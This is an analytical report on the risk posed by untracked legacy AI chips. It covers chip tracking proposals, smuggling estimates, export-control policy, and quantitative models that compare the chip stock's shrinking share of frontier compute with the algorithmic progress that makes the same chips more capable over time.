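# Absolute and Relative Measures of the Risk from Untracked AI Chips

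## Untracked AI chips and two ways to judge their risk

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games, and the American company Nvidia sells the most. Developers link thousands of these chips in a data centre to build and run the most capable models. Because these models depend so heavily on one kind of hardware, governments have tried to control who gets it. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022.

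Controls of this sort work only if somebody can find out where the chips end up. A chip is tracked if someone other than its holder, usually the maker or a regulator, can check its location. Chips that shipped before any such system covered them make up the legacy stock. Once new chips are tracked, this stock stops growing and slowly shrinks as chips fail or owners scrap them. People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether the stock becomes more or less dangerous as it ages.

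### Counting chips and computation

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert any collection of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same total computing speed. They measure speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. The older A100 performs a little under a third of that, so 300 A100s count as about 95 H100-equivalents. The newer B200 counts as a bit more than two. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so ten thousand chips count the same whether they are in one building or spread across fifty.

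Whether that omission matters depends on what the holder wants to do. Training creates a model: a developer runs a huge body of text or other data through it and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. What counts is the total number of operations. Ten thousand H100s that run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed perform

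10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

During a large training run, the chips must exchange data constantly, so the developer wants them in one well-connected cluster. Inference, which means running the finished model, has less need for a single cluster. One copy of a model often fits on one server or a few, and someone with untracked chips can run separate copies in different places. They also don't have to train a model first, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on sufficient hardware.

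### What tracking would reach

Older chips are untracked because no law required tracking when companies sold them, and the designer often didn't know where a chip went after the first sale. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is a chance to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, looks for diversion with trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and checks on buyers overseas. None of these gives it a continuous record of where each chip is.

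CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the fullest assessment of the alternatives. They judged physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification passed. In ping-based verification, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. Someone cheating can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure for the method's accuracy as about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough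 to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team had also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET expects tracking to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the shortcomings of tracking have received too little attention.

A ping can work with software alone, so in principle a maker could add it to chips it sold years ago. But whoever holds the chips has to install the software and keep the machine connected. A cloud company might do that so it can keep buying chips, but a smuggler's customer has strong reasons to refuse.

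The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would make chip tracking compulsory, had not become law by early December 2026. The original version, in Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before their export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026, calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who took part in the technical talks, said people at Nvidia had told him, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips.

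The House Foreign Affairs Committee nonetheless passed the bill 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. Its backers then tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval it needed to be included. Congress had not yet released the final text.

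An earlier draft shows how far back the law might reach, though negotiators may have changed it since. Huizenga (2026) offered that draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, to the House in June. It would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a ping, a periodic on-site audit or a reliable company's attestation that it still has the chips.

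The duty therefore applies only when a chip moves or changes hands. Read literally, it would cover an old chip that changes hands abroad after the rule takes effect, but not if the chip stayed in its rack. It would not apply to chips inside the United States. The draft also does not direct Commerce to cover chips that were neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, or to require hardware changes.

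Under a separate clause, Commerce "may" verify the owner and location of chips that companies have already exported, and may keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. This clause is the only part of Huizenga's text that plainly covers old chips that are not being moved, and it is optional. Even if Commerce uses it, the matching power to demand information covers companies involved with chips "being exported", which may leave officials with little information about a chip that a reseller shipped in 2023. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argued that the record should be compulsory, since it could help with today's enforcement and with verifying a later treaty. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also pointed out that the wait had doubled from 180 days to a year. If Congress passes the bill this month, exporters could keep adding untracked chips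 to the legacy stock until December 2027.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the purpose as verifying the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The software relies on data from the servers and on signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date.

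This requirement applies to customers whatever the age of their chips, so it covers the legacy stock better than the bill's main duty does. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs in use, so it works on installed machines. Older chips will be included if Nvidia insists that a provider enrol its whole fleet, but not if it insists only on new orders. Either way, Nvidia's leverage comes from future sales, so it has none over a buyer who never dealt with it.

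A third measure, the Commerce Department's November rules on remote access, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, as Martin explained. This requirement does not cover chips that have already shipped.

### How many chips are untracked

The legacy stock has a lawful part and a smuggled part, and the two are uncertain in different ways.

Most untracked chips were acquired lawfully. Nvidia and its competitors have sold millions of data-centre accelerators, nearly all to buyers who broke no rule. To estimate how many lawfully acquired chips remain untracked, analysts can take the number shipped before tracking began and subtract those that owners have retired, those that smugglers diverted, and those since enrolled in a tool such as Fleet Intelligence. Chip companies publish their revenue, so analysts can estimate shipments fairly well,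 but retirements are harder to count. Much of this stock is less mysterious than "untracked" suggests, because it sits in the data centres of well-known companies that keep their own inventories. But regulators have no independent way to check those inventories or to notice when a chip leaves.

The number of smuggled chips is uncertain. Tavenner cited an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equal to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate leaves out earlier smuggling, diversion to other countries, chips in third countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, and chips that China bought legally. The US government still permits sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, although Nvidia has stopped selling it under those licences, and the company made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced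 chips in China in its latest quarter, by Faisal's account.

Tavenner does not attribute the 450,000 figure or give a range for it, but Feldgoise's answers in the same interview explain why any range would be wide. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. To estimate the total, researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) built statistical models from those reports, but the models depend on an assumption about the share of smuggling that nobody has detected. The true total is twice the known one if half of all smuggling is hidden and ten times the known one if nine-tenths is, so the same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of five. CSET cautiously says that diversion is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing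 on December 3 that diversion occurs.

The computing power of the 450,000 chips also depends on which models they are. If all were A100s, they would equal about 140,000 H100-equivalents; if all were B200s, about a million. The true mix lies somewhere between such extremes. The comparison with supercomputers concerns total speed and does not mean that the chips have been gathered into one or two clusters. Chips spread among many owners are less useful for training than their total speed suggests.

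By this rough estimate, the 100,000 or so GPUs that Nvidia's tool now monitors equal about a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved into China in two years.

### Two arguments about the same chips

The relative argument compares the legacy stock with the frontier, meaning the largest computing resources and the most capable models that any developer has at the time. The frontier's computing power grows several-fold in a few years, while the legacy stock does not grow. The stock therefore shrinks relative to the frontier, its holders fall further behind, and on this view the risk from it fades.

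According to the absolute argument, the risk depends on what the chips can do, regardless of what anyone else has. Better methods reduce the computation that a given capability requires, and developers keep releasing stronger open-weight models that anyone can run. The same chips can therefore do more each year, including more harm.

These forecasts can both be true of the same chips, though they seem to conflict. In an invented example, a holder has 10,000 H100-equivalents and a frontier developer has 100,000. Training a model with some dangerous ability takes 5 million chip-days, meaning one H100-equivalent running for 5 million days or 5 million of them running for one day. Some years later, the frontier developer has ten times as many chips, and better methods have cut the computation needed to a tenth. Both changes are tenfold to keep the arithmetic simple.

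| | At the start | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Holder's chips (H100-equivalents) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Frontier developer's chips (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Holder's chips as a share of the frontier's | 10% | 1% |
| Chip-days needed to train the model | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Time the holder needs | 500 days | 50 days |
| Time the frontier developer needs | 50 days | half a day |

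The holder has fallen from a tenth of the frontier to a hundredth on the relative measure, but on the absolute measure it can now finish a project in seven weeks that would have taken well over a year. The frontier developer needed the same seven weeks at the start. Better data on chips would not settle which of these changes should worry a government more.

Whether the absolute or the relative measure is more useful depends on whether the harm comes from what the holder of untracked chips can do, or from what the holder can do compared with others. If a model trained on those chips lets its holder do something that nobody can block, the danger is little reduced by the fact that a richer developer could have trained the same model in an afternoon. The gap between them may matter more if the richer developer has used its years of lead to build a defence, or if the holder's aim was to beat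 that developer at something.

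## Why a fixed stock of chips shrinks relative to the frontier

The relative argument comes down to a fraction. Let S be the computing power of the legacy stock when tracking begins, in H100-equivalents. Chips fail or go to scrap at a yearly rate δ, so S·exp(−δt) remains after t years. Let F(t) be the quantity on the other side of the comparison, such as the computing power of all the AI chips in the world. The stock's share of it is

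share(t) = S·exp(−δt) / F(t).

If F grows at a steady rate g, this becomes

share(t) = share(0)·exp(−(g + δ)t).

Suppose F grows 2.5-fold a year (g = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92) and the stock loses 5% a year (δ ≈ 0.05). The stock's share of F then falls each year to 0.95/2.5 = 0.38 of its previous value. A share of 10% falls to 3.8% after one year, 1.4% after two and about 0.55% after three.

Nearly all of that decline comes from the growth of F. After three years, the share would be 0.64% if no chips failed and 0.33% if a fifth of them failed every year. If F stopped growing, the stock would still equal 8.6% of F after three years. The relative argument therefore depends mostly on a forecast of how fast F will grow, and much less on how long old chips last.

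### How fast computing power is growing

The 2.5-fold figure comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, which estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of July.

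Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI estimates how many chips five large designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have delivered, using revenue, prices and press reports. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by peak speed at 8-bit precision and doesn't subtract retired chips. Most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold either side of the central estimate. An error of that size in F would shift the relative argument's timetable by only about five months, because F grows 1.5-fold in that time.

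Juniewicz and You measured growth in sales, whereas the world's stock of chips is everything sold so far. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate approaches that rate. For example, if yearly sales are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6, the running total is 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4, so the total grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold, approaching 2.5-fold. The real figures are similar. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* put the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold.

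Li's headline number instead describes the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps). It combines chip sales with an index from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Memory and communication matter because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data from its memory or from another chip. Newer chips are much better at both, so old chips fall behind faster in this kind of inference than a count of H100-equivalents suggests. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the 10% stock would fall to 0.09% in three years. Epoch expects growth to slow, so 0.09% is better read as a lower limit than as a forecast.

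Older chips show the same effect. Suppose tracking had begun on January 1, 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which was most of the world's AI computing power at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the cumulative total had reached roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, so those chips made up only about 8% of it, even if every one of them still worked. The roughly 900,000 A100s among them made up 1.4%. The true shares were somewhat higher, because the estimates leave out chips sold before 2022 and don't cover Amazon, AMD or Huawei until 2024.

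### What to compare the stock with

The world's stock of chips is only one candidate for F, and the others have grown faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It also estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips grew about fourfold a year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

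If each of these trends continues, a stock that starts at 10% of F and loses 5% of its chips each year shrinks as follows.

| F | Yearly growth of F | Share after three years | Time for the share to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in the world | 2.6-fold | 0.49% | 27 months |
| Largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 0.24% | 22 months |
| OpenAI's chips | 4-fold | 0.13% | 19 months |
| Largest training run | 5-fold | 0.07% | 17 months |

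The starting share also depends on F. If the question is how much of the world's AI computing regulators cannot see, F should be the world's stock. The legacy stock as a whole then starts near 100%, since almost every chip sold before tracking began is untracked. Its share would fall to about 37% after one year, 13% after two and 5% after three. These shares are much larger than people usually have in mind when they call old chips negligible.

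The largest training run is the better comparison for judging whether a particular holder could build a frontier model. The 10,000 H100s from the earlier example perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is 7% of the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. If the largest run grows fivefold a year for three more years, the same chips would provide about 0.05% of its compute in 100 days.

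The table's fivefold yearly growth is close to the long-run trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of more than 500 systems, reports that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and attributes this mainly to larger supercomputers. But training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only while developers put a rising share of that stock into single runs or run them for longer. There is room for this to continue, since the Grok 4 run would have used less than 1% of the computation that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 could do in 100 days. It can't continue indefinitely, so the fivefold rate should eventually fall towards the growth rate of the whole stock.

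Comparing the stock with one rival's total can give a very different result, because not every rival is growing as fast as OpenAI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China. A stock equal to 1% of the world's chips would therefore equal about 10% of China's. If export controls limit a country's purchases of new chips, its F also grows more slowly, and old chips stay important there for longer.

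### How long old chips stay in use

Some chips break. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or GPU memory during 54 days of Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, Meta would have lost about 9% of the chips in a year if every fault had destroyed one. Technicians can often clear such faults with a reset or a repair, so permanent losses were probably lower. These chips were also nearly new and working at full load, so their failure rate may differ from that of six-year-old chips.

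Companies also retire chips that still work, and since 2025 there has been a dispute about how soon they should. They typically spread the cost of an AI chip over five or six years in their accounts. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry think the chips lose their value sooner, while Nvidia answers that second-hand buyers use older ones for inference and other work. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton CITP sided with the critics in *AI Chip Lifespans*. The hourly rent for an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 to $2.10 in December 2025, and an A100 cost $1.35. Kshirsagar thought these prices barely exceeded running costs, and argued that too few second-hand buyers had the power, cooling and expertise to absorb what the big companies would discard.

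Electricity accounts for little of the rent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 14 cents an hour. Staff, buildings and networking cost more, but an owner with an H100 already installed would rarely switch it off just to save electricity. Kshirsagar's stronger point is that many data centres can't get more power. In those data centres, an old chip uses power that could run a newer one and earn several times as much.

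The shortage of computing power, however, gives owners who can't get enough new chips a reason to keep their old ones running. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Mentions in research papers give a rough idea of when chips fall out of use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from the publishing arm of an investment firm, counted 15,327 mentions of the A100, almost the same as a year earlier and more than the 9,823 for the H100 and H200. Mentions of the V100, Nvidia's main AI chip from 2017, fell by 34%. Air Street Press acknowledges that papers are a poor guide to what companies and governments run in private, but the pattern suggests that δ is small for the first six years or so and then rises sharply.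 Software is probably part of the reason. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of CUDA, the software that most AI programs need to run on its chips, that no longer supports the V100's generation. Owners can stay on an older version, but new models and tools gradually stop working with it. Spare parts also become scarce at around the same time.

A government or covert group has less reason than a company to give up on old chips. A company weighs an old chip against the new one it could buy, but a holder that can't buy new chips, or would risk exposure by trying, only needs the old chip to be better than none. Such a holder also doesn't have to make a profit, and it can strip broken servers for parts and keep using old software that still works. However, buyers of smuggled chips can't return faulty ones to Nvidia, and old chips use more power for the same work (an A100 uses about 1.8 times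 as much as an H100), which makes a secret data centre harder to hide.

How quickly an owner loses or retires chips doesn't make much difference to the relative argument. If a company loses or retires 20% of its chips a year and a government loses 5%, a 10% share would fall below 1% in three years for either of them. The rate makes a large difference to the absolute argument, because after ten years the company would have 11% of its chips left and the government 60%.

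### Whether the stock stays fixed

The formula assumes that nobody adds to S. That is true of the legacy stock as a whole, but a particular holder can buy more old chips, and the falling prices that Kshirsagar described make this easier. Steady buying still doesn't keep up with exponential growth. A holder who starts at 10% of F and buys that number of chips again each year has four times as many after three years, while F has grown almost sixteenfold. The holder's share therefore falls to 2.6%, even if no chips fail.

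The size of the legacy stock depends more on when tracking begins than on how quickly chips fail. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, more than 60% of all chips ever sold were sold in the past twelve months. Each year of delay therefore makes the legacy stock about 2.6 times as large, a far bigger change than chip failures would cause in a decade.

Smuggling is a bigger problem for the relative argument, because the number of smuggled chips can grow along with sales. Suppose a constant fraction x of the computing power added to F each year escapes tracking. The untracked share then stops falling at about x·g/(g + δ), which is 0.95x at the growth and loss rates used above. If x is 1%, an untracked share that starts at 10% falls to 1.4% after three years, compared with 0.55% if there is no smuggling. If x is 5%, the share after three years is 5%, already close to its minimum of about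 4.75%.

If the estimate Tavenner cited of 450,000 chips smuggled into China is right, x for those chips was between 0.8% and 5.5% in 2024 and 2025, depending on the mix of models, since chip companies sold about 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide in those two years. Trade records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, the gap would cover fewer than 130,000 chips, or about 0.7% of worldwide sales, through a single country. Both figures date from before any tracking requirement, and x should fall if tracking raises smugglers' costs as CSET expects.

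## Why the same chips can do more each year

The absolute argument starts from how much computation a set of chips can perform. For training, that is

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, since it spends some time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The same number of A100s would perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 2% of the Grok 4 run. The owner could get 3.65 times as much computation by running the chips for a full year, and at most 2.5 times as much by raising utilisation, but neither gain can continue year after year.

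The same chips can do more each year because of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether through better methods or better data. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. If developers now need a tenth of the compute they needed in the base year, 10^25 FLOP of physical compute counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early use of the idea, estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 25 and more computation a factor of 300,000.

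A frontier developer gains from both factors. The holder of a fixed stock gains only from algorithms, and loses a little as chips fail. If C is the training compute at the start, δ is the chip loss rate and a is the rate of algorithmic progress (the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor), then

effective compute(t) = C·exp((a − δ)t).

At threefold progress a year, a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Even with chips wearing out at a rate of δ = 0.05, the stock's effective compute for training grows about 2.85-fold a year. This figure depends on a, and estimates of a vary widely.

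### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, roughly threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss (its error when predicting text) from its size, the amount of training data and the date. Any improvement over time that size and data don't explain counts as algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, across the 231 models in their data, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

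Anson Ho, the first author, reviewed the 2024 paper and later work in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, and strongly criticized the paper. The paper's equation assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill had argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

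Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, Scher took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

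A trend line fitted to only a few models can give an absurd rate of progress. Ho pointed out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain each month would equal a 244 million-fold gain in a year. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one reader objected that Scher's result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods.

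This objection matters less for old chips than for forecasts of the frontier. The holder of a fixed stock of chips is trying to match a level of capability that another developer has already reached, whether or not that developer used compute efficiently. The holder can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation is very useful for catching up to the best existing model, though it doesn't help a frontier developer surpass it.

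Ho also gives a comparison that needs few statistics. OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The scores of other GPT models show roughly how much compute the older methods would have needed to do as well. Comparing that amount with what gpt-oss-20b used implies progress of two- to fivefold a year, or about 30- to 3,000-fold over the five years. The 10,000 A100s in the example could train either model in about three days.

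Ho's best guess for all training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it includes post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes, so nobody has measured its trend properly, and Ho admits that the guess might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold, but both ranges rest on earlier studies of this kind, so they add little independent evidence.

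Experiments with compute held constant give much lower numbers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP each. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when the model learns to predict text.) At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), far less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would suggest. Patel and Han think their figure leaves out a good deal of progress, since they couldn't test methods that help only in larger runs, and they excluded synthetic data, text written by paid experts and post-training.

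Progress also differs by task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models also fit later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. The four stable benchmarks are hard to reconcile with a general rate of tenfold a year. A government worried about one dangerous ability would want the rate for that ability, which could be well above or below the average.

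Most of these estimates also rest on models from 2025 or earlier, so they may be out of date. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. We can't tell from loss alone how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods or data. If methods or data account for much of it, the older estimates of *a* are too low.

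Running a model has become more efficient too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that inference efficiency improves 3.22-fold a year (90% interval: 1.54- to 6.75-fold). This estimate is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science with open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, thinks most of the gain comes from distillation, in which small models are trained using ever better large ones. If so, how quickly old chips become more useful depends partly on how quickly frontier models improve.

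### Gains that grow with scale

The rates above treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that everyone gets, however many chips they have. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found reason to doubt this when they tried to identify the particular inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 equation implies for 2012–2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. Then they measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than 1.5-fold.

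Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine matters. Including other researchers' estimates for data, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) raised the total to about 76-fold, but left a factor of 290 unexplained.

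Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A·C^(−α).

Here C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the loss that they assume no model can go below. The exponent α, which determines how quickly more compute reduces the loss, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If an LSTM needs g times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same loss, setting the two curves equal gives

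g ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39.

Every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage is about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and about 90-fold at 10^18 FLOP. The Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with training compute.

The other large improvement was the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, when developers learned that their models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. By the paper's current figures, at the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP it uses for 2023, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction gave 3.7-fold and everything else gave 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, compared with about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP.

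If this is right, a developer can appear to make algorithmic progress just by buying chips. Byrnes imagines a field that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and invents nothing afterwards. As the field's training runs grow, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows too, and the standard method counts this as further progress. Someone with a fixed stock of chips benefits from the switch only once, at whatever scale those chips allow, and gains nothing more until someone invents something new.

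Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, reports from an earlier version of the paper's extrapolation that efficiency improved 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did historically, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

The yearly rate behind these totals is less clear. Tillman spreads them over 2017 to 2025, so that efficiency doubles every seven months with growing compute and every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) with fixed compute. But Ho converts a similar total of just over 20,000-fold into 2.23-fold a year, which implies a period of more than 12 years. The paper's own count supports the longer period, since it starts in 2012 and gives 2.1-fold a year up to 2023. Spread over 2012 to 2025, the 155-fold gain with fixed compute is only about 1.5-fold a year, a doubling every 21 months. Starting in 2017 is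 defensible because most of the gain came from the Transformer, which appeared that year, but the 13-month doubling is then a poor forecast unless an equally important invention is coming. Tillman acknowledges that without the Transformer, the doubling time would be much longer.

The 155-fold figure also describes a very small training run. One A100 performs 10^18 FLOP in a little over two hours, while the example cluster performs ten million times as much in its 100 days. The cluster's owner already gets nearly all the gains from Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, and would miss only future gains that require more than about 10^25 FLOP. Nobody knows how large those will be. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only until their efficiency multiplier equals the training compute T. In that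 case, if T stops growing, capability eventually stops rising at a level set by T², so a fixed stock might never reach some capabilities, however long its owner waited. The appendix also notes that researchers with fixed compute might get better at using small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

Gundlach and colleagues' numbers are uncertain because they extrapolate by five orders of magnitude or more from experiments on eight V100s, which used less than 10^17 FLOP for each LSTM. Over that range, small errors in the exponents lead to very large errors in the total. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves pinned to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The total also differs between versions of the paper, with the conference abstract giving 6,930-fold for the same years. Few researchers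 have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

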